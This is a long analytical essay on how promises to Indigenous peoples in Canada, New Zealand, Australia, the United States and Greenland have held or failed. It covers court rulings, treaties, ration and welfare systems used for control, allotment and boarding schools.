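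The Tsilhqot'in of central British Columbia began fighting logging on their land in the 1980s, and their trial alone took 339 days. In 2014 a unanimous Supreme Court declared that they held title to about 1,750 square kilometers, the first such declaration in Canada. The court rejected British Columbia's argument that title covered only small, intensively used sites. The Tsilhqot'in can decide how to use the land and keep the profits. A government that wants to use it must either get their consent or pass the *Sparrow* test.

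The Tsilhqot'in had left privately owned land out of their claim. The Cowichan Tribes of Vancouver Island could not do this as easily, because other people had built on their former fishing village in Richmond, a city beside Vancouver. In August 2025 Justice Barbara Young of the British Columbia Supreme Court ruled that the Cowichan held title to roughly 800 acres there. Powless (2026), in *B.C. landowner loses bid to reopen landmark Cowichan Aboriginal title case*, explains that the area includes federal, city and private land, and that the judge found the Crown had unjustifiably infringed Cowichan title by granting private titles on it. The Cowichan had not asked her to cancel the private titles. She declared most of the federal and city titles there invalid, but suspended that part of her order for 18 months.

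British Columbia, the federal government and the city of Richmond have appealed. Richmond wrote to owners that the ruling might compromise their titles, and *Why We All Win with the Cowichan Decision* (Boon, 2026) describes a year of panic about property rights that followed. The largest private owner, Montrose Properties, has about 120 hectares of industrial land in the area, more than a third of the total. It tried to reopen the case, arguing that it should have been included. *First Nation chief says landowner waited too long to challenge Cowichan title* (Gupta, 2026) reports that Justice Young refused, calling the attempt an "abuse of process" after a 513-day trial.

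The owners' worry is understandable, because no Canadian court has settled how Aboriginal title and private title can coexist on the same land. In a separate case in December 2025, New Brunswick's Court of Appeal held that judges could not declare Aboriginal title over private land. Only the Supreme Court of Canada can resolve the disagreement for the whole country.

### Treaty principles in New Zealand

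New Zealand courts can apply the Treaty of Waitangi only where a statute refers to it. In 1986 the Labour government was moving millions of hectares of Crown land to new state companies, which might later sell it. Māori feared that land they were claiming would end up in private ownership. Parliament added a section to the bill for these transfers, providing that nothing in the act allowed the Crown to act inconsistently with "the principles of the Treaty of Waitangi".

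Nobody had defined those principles. The New Zealand Māori Council, a statutory body, went to court to stop the transfers, and in 1987 the Court of Appeal ruled unanimously in its favour. The judges described the treaty as a partnership in which each side had to act reasonably and in good faith. They told the government to work out how to protect Māori claims before it transferred the land. Under a 1988 law that followed, the Waitangi Tribunal, a commission that investigates breaches of the treaty, can order the Crown to buy back transferred land, even from a later private owner, and return it to Māori.

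The Tribunal has rarely used that power, but the threat of it helped persuade the Crown to negotiate. From the 1990s, governments settled with one tribe after another, giving apologies, money and some land. Parliament also put references to treaty principles into dozens of other laws.

ACT, a small party in the coalition that took office in 2023, wanted to replace the judges' principles with its own. Its Treaty Principles Bill would have affirmed the government's full power to govern, limited distinctive Māori rights mostly to those agreed in Treaty settlements, and promised everyone equality before the law. A referendum would have decided whether it took effect. In November 2024 about 40,000 people marched to Parliament against it. A parliamentary committee received about 300,000 submissions, a record, and roughly 90 percent opposed the bill. In April 2025 Parliament rejected it by 112 votes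 to 11, with only ACT in favor.

No legal rule prevented Parliament from passing the bill, but ACT's coalition partners had promised to support it only as far as select committee. The vote is poor evidence that Parliament had become unwilling to narrow Māori rights, because the same coalition passed the stricter foreshore law six months later. That law was a technical change, whereas the bill was sweeping and had drawn huge protests.

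The election of November 2026 left open whether the coalition can narrow treaty rights further. *The final 2026 election results are in, but who actually won?* (MacManus, 2026) gives the three coalition parties 65 of the 130 seats, one short of a majority, including 13 for ACT, two more than in 2023. Labour, the Greens and Te Pāti Māori (the Māori Party) won 58, and the centrist Opportunity party won the remaining seven. *Kingmaker or spoiler?* (Oliver, 2026) reports that the prime minister, Christopher Luxon, has begun talks with Opportunity despite promising not to work with it, and that a government is unlikely before the new year. Rātana (2026) interviewed five Māori leaders for *‘Another long three years’* before the final count, and some were worried that the coalition might return. If it does, its power to narrow treaty rights will depend on what Opportunity demands in return for its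 seven votes.

### Victoria's treaty

Australia had no treaty with its Indigenous peoples until November 2025, when the state of Victoria signed one with an elected assembly of Aboriginal Victorians. A statute gives the treaty legal effect. The Australian Human Rights Institute's *The new Victorian government has vowed to repeal the First Nations Treaty* describes Gellung Warl, the institution created under the treaty. One part is the assembly, which brings Aboriginal views into government decisions. A second monitors the government's performance, and a third continues the work of an inquiry into past injustice.

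In *Governing for All Victorians Means All Victorians* (2026), Westerman, who supports the treaty, stresses that it gives no veto over Parliament and that Gellung Warl answers to the same watchdogs as other public bodies. These limits made the treaty easier to defend as harmless, but also easy to remove.

Victoria's opposition coalition promised to repeal the treaty law and won the state election on November 28, 2026, ending 12 years of Labor rule (Xinhua, *Opposition coalition wins state election in Australia's Victoria*, 2026). Few voters can have decided on the treaty alone, since Labor also faced criticism over debt, crime and alleged corruption. *New Vic Premier removes Indigenous flags from briefing room* (Brennan, 2026) reports that the new premier, Jess Wilson, confirmed the repeal plan the day after she took office. She says repeal will save $1 billion over ten years, but that figure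 leaves out the cost of a new First Nations department she also announced. Even on her figure, the treaty costs each of Victoria's roughly seven million people about $14 a year.

Victoria's government has promised to repeal the treaty law within 100 days, as Pakana notes in *What Now for Victoria's Treaty?*. The upper house is unlikely to stop it, because One Nation, a right-wing party that also opposes the treaty, holds the balance of power there, according to MacroBusiness' *For some a One Nation triumph, for others a deep disappointment* (2026). A newly elected government in Queensland had already introduced a bill to repeal that state's Path to Treaty Act and closed the inquiry the Act had set up, as Brennan (2024) reports in *Queensland government shuts down truth-telling Inquiry*.

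The treaty's supporters have two possible defenses. The first is that repeal could breach racial discrimination law, as Jabri Markwell (2026) argues in *Jess Wilson plans to repeal the Treaty*. Federal law overrides state law in Australia, and in 1988 the High Court used the federal Racial Discrimination Act to strike down a Queensland statute that would have wiped out Torres Strait Islanders' land claims. But that case concerned land rights older than the state, and a right to be consulted by a body that Parliament created last year looks much weaker. The second defense is that repealing the main act would not automatically remove the parts of the treaty system that rest on separate laws, or the fund that supports Aboriginal negotiators, which is a charitable trust designed to last forever. Parliament could still pass further laws to remove them.

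### Six features compared

Six features might explain why a promise lasts. It may be entrenched, or precisely worded. A body with power of its own may enforce it, and the majority may lose little by keeping it. Other people's property titles may depend on the same document, so those people would endanger their own property by rejecting it. And the people who hold the right may be able to keep suing for decades.

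| Case | Entrenched? | Precise? | Strong enforcer? | Low cost to the majority? | Others' titles rest on it? | Claimant able to sue for decades? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Winters*, 1908 | Against states, not Congress | No | Yes | At first | Yes | No, the US sued |
| Boldt, 1974 | Against states, not Congress | Partly | Yes | For most, not for fishers | Yes | Yes |
| *McGirt*, 2020 | Against states, not Congress | On boundaries | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Yes |
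| *Brackeen*, 2023 | Against states, not Congress | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tsilhqot'in, 2014 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cowichan, 2025 | Yes | No | So far | No | No, they conflict with it | Yes |
| Māori Council, 1987 | No | No | While the statute lasts | Moderate | Partly | Yes |
| Victoria, 2025 | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Too early to tell |

Every right that has held so far had a strong enforcer, and Victoria's treaty has none. This reasoning could be circular, because the easiest way to tell that a court is strong is to see people obey it. But the Supreme Court, which failed to free Samuel Worcester promptly, had more enforcement behind it when it upheld the Boldt decision, and that change was visible before anyone complied. By 1974 a federal judge could call on marshals, the Coast Guard and federal fisheries officers, and recent presidents had sent troops to enforce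 desegregation orders.

Entrenchment is nearly as common, if it means protection from the government that wanted to break the promise. The states of Washington and Oklahoma had no power to repeal a federal treaty. New Zealand is the exception. Its 1987 ruling has lasted almost 40 years without entrenchment, probably because both main parties preferred negotiated settlements to prolonged litigation. The ruling's influence now depends on whether the next government keeps references to the Treaty of Waitangi in other laws.

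Precise wording seems to matter less than one might expect. The agreement in *Winters* did not mention water rights, section 35 lists no rights, and nobody had defined the principles of the Treaty of Waitangi in 1987. Vague language helped in each case because judges read it generously. With hostile judges it would have been a weakness, as it was for the Suquamish in *Oliphant*. Victoria's statute is detailed, but that does not protect it from repeal.

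Low cost helps a legal protection survive, but it is not enough. The Boldt decision survived even though it took income from thousands of fishers, while Victoria's treaty, which costs voters a few dollars each, may last little more than a year. The treaty's opponents objected to more than the money, and a dispute about equal citizenship can turn voters against a cheap policy. Wilson described the national and state flags as "unifying" when she removed the Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander flags from her briefing room.

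In two cases, the tribes had a strong argument because settlers' land titles came from the same agreements as the tribes' rights. The 1888 agreement had opened the Milk River land to the farmers, and non-Indian property in western Washington came from the same treaties as the fishing right. The settlers could not easily rely on one part of an agreement while rejecting another. The argument has limited force, because Congress could confirm the titles and cancel the tribes' rights. In Richmond, by contrast, owners hold titles from a Crown that had no treaty with the Cowichan, so they have strong reason to want the ruling overturned.

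Most of the successful claims took a long time and needed a persistent claimant. Governments understood this, and from 1927 to 1951 Canada made it an offense to raise money for an Indian land claim without official permission. Few claims went forward in those years. In the United States, the Native American Rights Fund (NARF), a nonprofit law firm, and the National Congress of American Indians have coordinated arguments before the Supreme Court since 2001. NARF's *Honoring the Work of the Tribal Supreme Court Project* (2026) lists *McGirt* and *Brackeen* among the recent victories. The Gros Ventre and Assiniboine had no such organizations in 1905 and won because the federal government sued for them. They then waited a century for the water, partly because they could not make the government do more.

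### What institutions can do when power is very unequal

Spirling found that a change in treaty procedure made little difference to the terms tribes received. This supports the pessimistic view that a weaker party keeps what the stronger one is content to let it keep, and that courts only record the outcome.

Much of the history fits, above all *Lone Wolf*. Even a ruling in a tribe's favor can prompt Congress to act. In 1987 the Supreme Court held that California could not regulate gambling on reservations. Kalt and Singer point out that the Indian Gaming Regulatory Act, passed the next year, limited the power tribes had won in court, though newspapers credit it with making tribes richer. Under the act, a tribe that wants a full casino generally has to negotiate terms with the state.

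Washington State gave way in Boldt to the United States, not to the Nisqually, so a pessimist can also explain the case as a contest between strong parties. But the United States was on the Nisqually's side because federal lawyers and judges were enforcing a treaty promise from 1855. That promise had brought the tribes little for over a century, and the enforcement came when tribes across the country were regaining political influence. Without the treaty text, the tribes could have asked for a share of the salmon but would have had no claim to half.

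A comparison within the same case supports this. Five other groups in the region, including the Duwamish and the Snoqualmie, asked to share in the treaty catch. They were also descended from people covered by the treaties, and had no more military or electoral power than the tribes that won. In 1979 Boldt ruled that they held no treaty rights because they had not kept up a continuous tribal organization. The comparison isn't perfect, because weak organization may have hurt them in other ways too. But the balance of power alone can't easily explain why the winning tribes got half the harvest while these groups got none.

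Canada is the best evidence that legal protections can hold against a much stronger power, because section 35 of its constitution binds the national government as well as the provinces. A few thousand Tsilhqot'in defeated British Columbia in court, and the province could not simply pass a law to override the judgment. However, the land was remote, and few voters had anything to lose. The Cowichan ruling brings the same constitutional right into conflict with owners of expensive property in a large city. Parliament cannot repeal section 35 to protect those owners, but the appeal judges could narrow Aboriginal title or accept the old land grants as justified under the *Sparrow* test.

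## Food, money and services in exchange for control

The Sioux treaty of 1868 required three-quarters of the men to approve land sales, the same rule that failed to protect the Kiowa. Congress threatened to stop feeding the Sioux unless they gave up the Black Hills, and in 1876 federal commissioners got about one man in ten to sign an agreement doing so.

In a welfare-for-control bargain, a stronger party gives a weaker one food, money or services and gains power over its decisions. Usually, a people first loses its livelihood and comes to need outside support. The giver, which can withhold that support, then attaches conditions. These spread from the support itself to other matters, such as where people live, how they raise their children and whether they give up land.

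Dependence weakens a nation's bargaining position more than military defeat alone. A nation that cannot win a war can still bargain because fighting it is expensive. But a state that feeds the nation saves money by stopping deliveries, and can use that threat to make the nation choose between accepting an offer and going hungry.

### The Black Hills

The Fort Laramie Treaty of 1868 ended a war in which the Sioux, led by Red Cloud, had won most of what they fought for. The Supreme Court's later opinion, reproduced by FindLaw, sets out the terms. The United States reserved about half of present-day South Dakota for the Sioux, including the Black Hills, and they kept the right to hunt on certain lands outside the reservation while there were enough bison. For four years, the government would give a pound of meat and a pound of flour a day to anyone on the reservation who needed it. Even this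 favorable treaty encouraged the Sioux to give up hunting for farming, by promising $10 a year to each person who kept hunting and $20 to each who took up farming.

The rations were supposed to supplement hunting until the Sioux could live by farming. But game became scarce sooner than officials expected, and farming developed slowly. After the right to rations expired in 1872, Congress no longer had to pay for food, though it continued to do so, spending more than $1 million in each of the next two years.

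In 1874 an army expedition under George Custer reported gold in the Black Hills. The next year federal commissioners offered to buy the Hills from the Sioux for $6 million or rent them for $400,000 a year. The Sioux leaders knew about the gold and wanted at least $70 million. After the talks failed, President Ulysses Grant secretly decided that the army would stop keeping miners out.

In December 1875 the government ordered Sioux hunters outside the reservation to return by the end of January, which the winter made impossible, and then sent the army after them. The Sioux and their allies defeated Custer at the Little Bighorn in June 1876, but most had to surrender within a year. The army took the guns and horses of those who surrendered, so they could no longer hunt.

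In August 1876 Congress barred further spending on food for the Sioux until they gave up the Black Hills and their outside hunting grounds. Some historians see this as revenge for Custer's defeat, though the Supreme Court was not convinced that the timing showed it. Government commissioners brought a finished agreement and presented it only to chiefs and other leading men. Congress enacted it in February 1877, taking more than seven million acres. In return, the government promised rations until the Sioux could support themselves, but only if their children attended school and those living on good farmland worked, so it also used food to influence how families lived.

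The Sioux could not sue over this until Congress gave them permission in 1920, and they lost in 1942. They tried again before a new claims commission, and in 1980 the Supreme Court ruled for them, eight to one. The justices upheld an award of $17.1 million, the estimated value of the Hills in 1877 and almost three times what federal commissioners had originally offered. With interest at 5 percent a year, the award came to about $105 million.

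The government argued that it had already spent at least $43 million on rations. The Court replied that nobody in Congress in 1877 had treated the food as a fair price for the land. The Court saw the rations as compensation for the loss of the hunting life. Justice Rehnquist, dissenting, preferred the 1942 court's view that Congress had given food and grazing land in exchange for the Hills, believing this served both sides. His reading is hard to reconcile with the threat of August 1876, because a Congress that thought the exchange was fair would not usually need to threaten the Sioux with starvation.

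The Sioux tribes have refused the money because, according to a statement quoted by Fortune (2024), the Hills were never for sale. The Interior Department holds the award in trust and invests it. Nauman, a journalist, reports speculation that it has earned more than $1 billion. In 2025 the Oglala Sioux asked the department not to reveal the balance to a CNN reporter, partly because they feared publicity would put pressure on tribal leaders to pay it out. The concern is reasonable, because the money becomes harder for a poor people to refuse as the fund grows.

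The tribes have kept their claim to the land by refusing the money, but they have not regained the land. They have had some success in limiting what others do there. *Protecting the Black Hills and Pe'Sla* (First Nations Development Institute, 2026) describes how a company withdrew its plan for exploratory drilling after a court temporarily blocked it.

### How long the loss of the bison lasted

*The Slaughter of the Bison and Reversal of Fortunes on the Great Plains* (Feir, Gillezeau and Jones) measures what happened to the nations that had depended on bison. The herds shrank from about eight million to fewer than 500 in less than two decades. In 1871 European tanners found a way to make commercial leather from bison hides, and by one estimate traders shipped a million hides to England and France in 1875 alone. Army commanders encouraged the killing because they thought the nations would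 not settle on reservations while the herds lasted. *The Bureau of Indian Affairs and the Federal Trust Obligation* (McCarthy 2004) recounts that the head of the Bureau apologized in 2000 for the agency's part in this and other harms.

Feir and colleagues compared nations that relied on bison and lost them quickly with nations that had never relied on them. To identify which nations relied on bison, they used anthropologists' records of diet as well as maps, because some nations, such as the Mandan, lived among the herds but mostly farmed. They first compared height, which reflects childhood nutrition, using measurements of some 15,000 Native Americans taken around the 1890s by a team led by the anthropologist Franz Boas. Among people born before the slaughter, those from bison nations were about 2.7 centimeters taller than those from the other nations, but nearly all of that advantage was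 gone for people born after it.

The other effects were also large:

- In the early twentieth century, child mortality was 16 percentage points higher in the bison nations.
- Their members were 19 percentage points less likely to report an occupation.
- From the second half of the twentieth century to the present, income per person has averaged 25 percent less.

The evidence on height is stronger than the evidence on income because it covers people from the same nations born before and after the slaughter. The income data begin only in 1945, so comparing incomes requires adjusting for other differences between the nations. The income gap remained after the economists adjusted for geography, farmland, the division of reservations into private plots and several measures of self-government.

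A lack of credit may help explain why the gap lasted. Bison nations with banks nearby in 1870 later caught up more and were more likely to enter industries that needed capital. Nations with little access to credit were more likely to take up farming, which the BIA promoted and financed. People also could not easily move away to find work, because they generally needed an agent's permission to leave the reservation.

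The study measures poverty, so it cannot show how much control the nations lost. But it helps explain why emergency support lasted so long. In 1877 Congress did not expect the Sioux to need rations for long, but the government kept paying for them for about 75 years.

### Annuities, rations and passes

Many treaties promised annual payments, or annuities, for land. The government owed this money, but officials often controlled it. The 1854 treaty that protected Nisqually fishing let the president decide how to spend the purchase money for the tribes' benefit. It also let him withhold the share of anyone who drank alcohol. Elsewhere, officials could take compensation for thefts out of a tribe's annuity. The Encyclopedia of the Great Plains notes that governments used the nations' own land payments to fund programs meant to turn Native people into Christian farmers.

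A late payment could do great harm. In the summer of 1862 the Dakota of Minnesota were hungry, and their annuity had not arrived. The federal agent refused to release most of the food in his warehouse until the money came, and traders stopped giving credit. In August some of the Dakota went to war. The annuity, paid in gold, reached a nearby fort a day after the first killings. Congress then canceled the Dakota's treaties and annuities.

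On the Canadian prairies, the first two numbered treaties gave the Crown 52,400 square miles. The Cree and Chippewa got reserves, a school, farm implements, and $3 a person at signing and each year after. In 1876, Cree negotiators, worried about the decline of the bison, got a promise of help in a famine added to Treaty 6.

The bison had almost disappeared from the Canadian prairies by 1879, and officials used food to control where Indigenous bands settled. They largely denied it to bands that had not signed a treaty and to others that would not move to the reserves officials had chosen. The Cree chief Big Bear had held out for better terms since 1876, but he signed in December 1882 because his followers were starving. That year the prime minister, John A. Macdonald, assured Parliament that agents were keeping costs down "by refusing food until the Indians are on the verge of starvation".

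After an armed uprising in 1885, Canadian officials introduced a pass system. Anyone who wanted to leave a reserve, even to visit a child at boarding school, needed a pass signed by the local agent. The mounted police knew that no statute authorized this, and some of their commanders were reluctant to enforce it. But agents could deny rations to people who left without permission, so they could control movement without a new law. The system lasted in some places into the 1930s or later.

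Annuities also lost value, because most were fixed sums. Canada still pays members of many First Nations C$5 a year. In 1850 the Crown promised the Anishinaabe north of Lakes Huron and Superior that their payments would rise if the land proved profitable enough, but it kept the payments at C$4 a person from 1875. In 2024 the Supreme Court of Canada called this a dishonorable breach. By then the Anishinaabe north of Lake Huron had negotiated a C$10 billion settlement.

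### Trust accounts and the *Cobell* case

When the US government divided reservations into private plots, it kept legal title to many of them as trustee. It leased the land to ranchers, loggers and oil companies and was supposed to pass the income on to the owners through individual accounts. The owners did not have to do anything to earn this money, but they could not check whether the government had paid them what it owed.

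Elouise Cobell, a banker and member of the Blackfeet Nation, sued in 1996 on behalf of about 300,000 account holders. In a 2002 ruling quoted by McCarthy, a federal judge called the accounts "the gold standard for mismanagement by the federal government". An appeals court later set aside parts of that ruling, but the government still could not produce reliable records. The plaintiffs said up to $47 billion was at stake. Another judge awarded $455.6 million in 2008, but an appeals court set that award aside too.

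In 2009 the Obama administration agreed to settle Cobell's lawsuit over mismanaged trust funds for $3.4 billion. After 14 years of litigation, according to Nonprofit Quarterly, Cobell was still waiting for Congress to approve the deal, which it did at the end of 2010. More than half the money was for buying small shares in land and transferring them to tribes, so account holders received well under half. Another trust fund case began in 1992 and ended about 30 years later with $59 million for several tribes and 39,003 individuals, according to the Interior Department.

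McCarthy also notes that by 1996 more than 1,050 investigations, reports and studies had dealt with reorganizing the BIA, many of them scathing. Yet tribal leaders often defend the agency when politicians propose abolishing it. They have good reason to, since a people that depends on a bad trustee may still be worse off without it. The BIA manages tribal land and delivers services, and termination in the 1950s ended such support for many tribes.

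### The Northern Territory intervention

In June 2007 an official inquiry reported that sexual abuse of children was serious and widespread in Aboriginal communities in Australia's Northern Territory. Its first recommendation stressed genuine consultation with those communities. Within a week John Howard's federal government announced an emergency intervention without consulting them. The intervention covered 73 communities. The government sent in extra police, soldiers and medical teams, restricted alcohol, and took compulsory five-year leases over many townships.

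It also introduced "income management". Officials set aside half of each person's regular welfare payments to be spent only on essentials such as food, rent and clothing. This applied to almost everyone on benefits in the listed communities, including people without children and people who handled money well. Parliament suspended the protections of the Racial Discrimination Act for these measures. The High Court had used that act in 1988 to protect Torres Strait Islanders' land claims, but Parliament could set it aside by an ordinary majority.

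The government also planned to end a program in these communities under which Aboriginal organizations paid people wages for local jobs. One reason was that officials could manage welfare payments but not wages, so moving workers onto welfare would bring their income under federal control.

In 2010 the government restored the act's protections and kept income management by extending it to some non-Aboriginal people in the territory. About nine in ten of those affected were still Aboriginal. A 2014 evaluation, which the government commissioned from three research institutions, found no substantial evidence that compulsory income management had changed what people bought or improved their lives, and concluded that it had made many people more dependent on welfare.

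The original scheme may have done harm. The economist Stefanie Schurer and her colleagues compared communities that entered it at different times in 2007 and 2008. School attendance fell by about 5 percent in the first five months, then returned to its earlier level. Babies whose mothers were under the scheme during pregnancy weighed roughly 85 grams less at birth. Other parts of the intervention began in the same period, so income management may not explain the whole difference. Still, the studies give little evidence that it helped children.

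Some people liked income management. Women in particular said it helped them refuse relatives who asked for money, and volunteers reported better results than people whom officials had placed on it. This is a good argument for offering the scheme to anyone who wants it, but a weak one for imposing it on whole communities.

### Casino dividends among the Eastern Cherokee

The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians descends mostly from Cherokees who avoided removal and stayed in the mountains of North Carolina. In the mid-1990s it began sharing gambling profits with its members, and in 1997 it opened a large casino. The tribal government received half of the profits, and all members received equal shares of the other half, paid twice a year. Adults could spend the money as they liked. The tribe held children's shares until they grew up, but released them earlier to those who finished high school.

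By chance, researchers had been following 1,420 children in the area since 1993, about a quarter of them Eastern Cherokee. The non-Cherokee children received no dividends, so they could serve as a comparison group. The Cherokee children also benefited for different lengths of time, since those who were 9 when the study began spent more years at home with the extra income than those who were 13.

The economist Randall Akee and his colleagues used both comparisons in a 2010 paper. In the poorest households, an extra $4,000 a year gave children about one more year of education by age 21 and made them 22 percent less likely to commit a minor crime at 16 or 17. Their parents did not work less. In later work, Akee and others found that children from the poorer families were more likely to vote as adults, although the money did not change how often their parents voted.

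The younger children also spent longer near a casino that created jobs and funded tribal services, so the dividends may not explain all the benefits. Another study found more accidental deaths in the months when the tribe made large payments. That might be a reason to pay smaller sums more often, but it does not show that outsiders should decide how people spend the money.

The federal government has some control even here. The tribe needs an agreement with North Carolina to run the casino, and the Interior Department must approve its plan for dividing the profits. But the money comes from the tribe's own business, and members who dislike the tribe's decisions can vote out the council.

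### Greenland's block grant

Denmark pays Greenland's government a yearly block grant, which the Self-Government Act of 2009 set at about 3.4 billion kroner and linked to Danish prices and wages. In 2024 the grant was 4.3 billion kroner, 53 percent of the Greenlandic government's revenue but about 0.1 percent of Denmark's economic output, according to a Danske Bank analysis carried by FXStreet (2025). That is roughly 75,000 kroner, or $12,000, for each of Greenland's 57,000 residents. Denmark also pays for defense, police and courts, according to ArcticToday.

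Greenland's elected parliament decides how to spend the grant, without needing Danish ministers' approval for its budget. The health service shows how much that can matter. When Denmark ran it in the 1960s and 1970s, Danish doctors fitted thousands of Greenlandic women and girls with contraceptive devices, many without their knowledge or consent. Denmark's prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, apologized to the women in 2025. Greenland has run the service since 1992, and Denmark no longer makes its rules, though Danish money still helps pay for it.

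Greenland's bargaining position improved that year because President Donald Trump wanted the United States to take control of the island. In September, Frederiksen and Greenland's prime minister, Jens-Frederik Nielsen, signed an agreement worth another 1.6 billion kroner over four years, High North News reported. This adds about 9 percent to the annual grant, but the money is for particular investments, such as ports and health care. Arab News' *Denmark pledges $253 million for Greenland's infrastructure, healthcare* describes it as part of a Danish effort to improve strained relations. The US administration repeated its interest in January 2026, according to FXStreet (2026).

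The grant has not made Greenland's finances secure. Danmarks Nationalbank, the Danish central bank, found that they worsened sharply in 2025, when the treasury nearly ran out of cash. The 2026 budget therefore included cuts or other tightening. The grant also buys less when prices rise faster in Greenland than in Denmark, because it follows Danish prices and wages, according to the Greenlandic government's *Politisk-Økonomisk beretning 2026* (2026). In the year to January 2026, consumer prices rose 3.7 percent in Greenland and 0.8 percent in Denmark.

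Greenland also has little other income. Fish and shellfish make up most of its exports, and shrimp stocks are shrinking. Many government-owned companies cannot afford to pay dividends, according to budget documents published by Inatsisartut, the parliament. Mining is still tiny. If it grows, Denmark will reduce the grant by half of any mineral revenue Greenland's government earns above 75 million kroner a year.

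The grant does constrain one very important decision, which is whether to become independent. Greenlanders have a legal path to independence, and Danish leaders say they will respect Greenlanders' wishes. But an independent Greenland could not count on the grant, so it might have to replace about half of its government's revenue. That prospect can affect how people vote even if Denmark threatens no one.

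### What separates the cases

| Case | Legal right to the support? | Who received it? | Main conditions | Other income? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sioux rations in 1876 | No | Individuals and families | Giving up the Black Hills | Very little |
| Sioux rations after 1877 | Yes, by statute | Individuals and families | Schooling and farm work | Very little |
| Canadian rations in the 1880s | Partly, under Treaty 6 | Bands and families | Living on a reserve, work, later passes | Very little |
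| US trust accounts | Yes | Individuals | None on conduct, but federal management | Varied |
| Northern Territory, 2007 | Yes, by statute | Individuals | Half reserved for essentials | Little in remote areas |
| Eastern Cherokee dividends | Yes, under tribal rules | Members and the tribal government | None for adults | Wages |
| Greenland's grant | Yes, by statute | Greenland's government | None on ordinary policy | Fishing and taxes |

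A legal right to the money gives only limited protection if the giver can change the terms. Aboriginal people in the Northern Territory had a right to welfare payments until Australia's Parliament changed what that right included. Denmark's parliament could in principle change the Self-Government Act too, but cutting Greenland's grant might push Greenland toward independence or the United States, and would save Denmark very little. Greenland's ability to leave therefore protects the grant at least as much as the statute does.

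It also matters who receives the money. Greenland's government can plan a budget, hire staff and bargain with Denmark, whereas a family at a ration warehouse had to deal with the agent alone. But payments to individuals need not weaken them if they control whoever pays them, as Eastern Cherokee voters largely do. The same would apply to a universal basic income after automation.

Some conditions are reasonable because they concern the program being funded. Taxpayers can fairly ask for accounts showing that money for a hospital went to the hospital, and the safeguard for trust assets in the Hoopa Valley Tribe's forestry agreement was a condition of the same kind. The threat of 1876 and the pass system instead used food to gain control over land and movement.

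Having another source of income probably matters most, because it lets the weaker party refuse what the stronger power offers. In 1876 the Sioux could not refuse rations without starving. Since 1980 they have refused more than $100 million because they can live without it, even though they are still among the poorest people in the United States. Greenland is in between. It could turn down the extra investment money without a crisis, but losing the block grant would force it to close schools and clinics or find another sponsor.

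### Did the rations save lives?

One could argue in defense of the ration system that people would otherwise have starved. The last bison herds on the northern plains were gone by 1883, and few Sioux could yet live by farming. Government food kept many people alive, and outside services later saved many more. Infant mortality among Native Americans fell from about 63 deaths per 1,000 births in the mid-1950s, when the US Public Health Service took over their health care, to about 9 in the late 1990s.

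This is a strong argument for sending food and doctors, but it does not justify the conditions attached to them. Congress fed the Sioux in 1873 and 1874 without taking the Black Hills, and it could have continued. It also provided too little food. A historian quoted in the Supreme Court's opinion found hunger close to starvation, or worse, on some reservations in each of the 25 years after the Civil War.

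Many members of Congress saw rations as charity and wanted to end them, so Congress might have stopped paying for the Sioux's food if it had not received land in return. But the government had helped create the need for rations by driving the Sioux from their hunting grounds and taking their horses and guns. A Senate committee concluded in 1974 that the government had committed two wrongs, taking first the Sioux's livelihood and then their land, and that the rations should not count as payment for both.

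A government can keep paying for a service after giving up much of its control, as the United States has done with Indian health care. Under self-determination contracts and compacts, tribes now run more than half of the federally funded Indian health system, hiring the staff and setting many of the priorities. They still depend on Congress for most of the money, and it has long given them too little.

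## How a people's own institutions were broken up and rebuilt

A tribe that wants to run its own clinic needs a government that can sign the contract, hire the doctors and account for the money. Rights and leverage also depend on such a government, because somebody has to be able to refuse an offer on behalf of the whole people, and the members have to stand by the refusal. If nobody can, the stronger party looks for someone who will accept, as American officials did when they signed the Treaty of New Echota with a minority of the Cherokees.

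Suppose ten families share a pasture that is worth 10 to each of them as long as it stays whole. A buyer offers each family 6 for its part. All ten are better off if they all refuse. But once some sell and the fences go up, the rest is worth only 4 to each family that stayed, so a family that expects its neighbors to sell should sell too. A council that can forbid sales prevents this. The buyer therefore gains by getting rid of the council, or by making each family the owner of its part, with the right to sell without the council's permission.

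### Allotment

The Dawes Act of 1887 let the president divide a reservation into private plots whether or not the tribe agreed. The government held each plot in trust, initially for 25 years. During that time the owner could not sell or mortgage the plot, and the state could not tax it. The owner then got full title. In 1906 Congress allowed the Secretary of the Interior to grant full title early to owners whom officials judged "competent". *The Effect of Land Allotment on Native American Households* (Dippel and Frye, 2019) compares this to a modern welfare program that pays people for changing how they live, because a household had to prove it was competent in order to get the full value of its land.

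Full title put an owner's land at risk, because the owner now owed property tax and could borrow against the land. Many lost their plots to the county or a creditor, and others sold because they needed cash. For a few years after 1917, officials issued full titles to people who had not asked for them.

Tribal land shrank from about 138 million acres in 1887 to roughly 50 million in 1934. About 60 million acres of the loss was land that tribes ceded or that the government sold as "surplus" after handing out the plots, and about 27 million was plots that individual owners lost or sold. Marginal Revolution's *The decline in Native American wealth* (2024) quotes a study that found Native wealth per person fell by nearly half between 1912 and 1927. The collapse of farm prices after the First World War, which also hurt white farmers, may explain some of that fall. But the study also found that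 some Native communities had been rich in 1912, so the people affected by allotment were not all poor to begin with.

President Theodore Roosevelt approved of the act's effect on tribal government, and in 1901 he called the act "a mighty pulverizing engine to break up the tribal mass". Where outsiders bought plots, the tribe was left with a patchwork of land that it could not easily police or zone, as the Swinomish later found.

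Plots that stayed in trust had a different problem, because they gained more owners with each generation. When an owner died without a will, the heirs inherited shares in the whole plot, and their heirs inherited shares of those shares. In 1987 the Supreme Court described a 40-acre plot in the Dakotas with 439 owners. It earned $1,080 a year, of which a third of the owners each received less than five cents. The BIA estimated that it spent $17,560 a year administering the plot.

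Congress stopped allotment in 1934 and left the plots that were still in trust there indefinitely. This kept them in Native hands, but Dippel and Frye, in later work, note that land nobody can freely transfer makes poor security for a loan and gives its owners less reason to invest. Allotment therefore left families with land that they could easily lose or that was hard to put to use. A tribe that owned its land in common had been able to avoid both problems.

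### Boarding schools

In 1879 an army officer, Richard Henry Pratt, opened a boarding school for Native children in Carlisle, Pennsylvania, and many other schools copied it. Staff cut the children's hair, gave them English names, punished them for speaking their own languages and put them to work for part of the day. Some children did not go home for years. In 2024 the Interior Department counted 417 schools that the federal government had run or supported since 1819, and identified at least 973 children who died at them. Canada and its churches ran a similar system.

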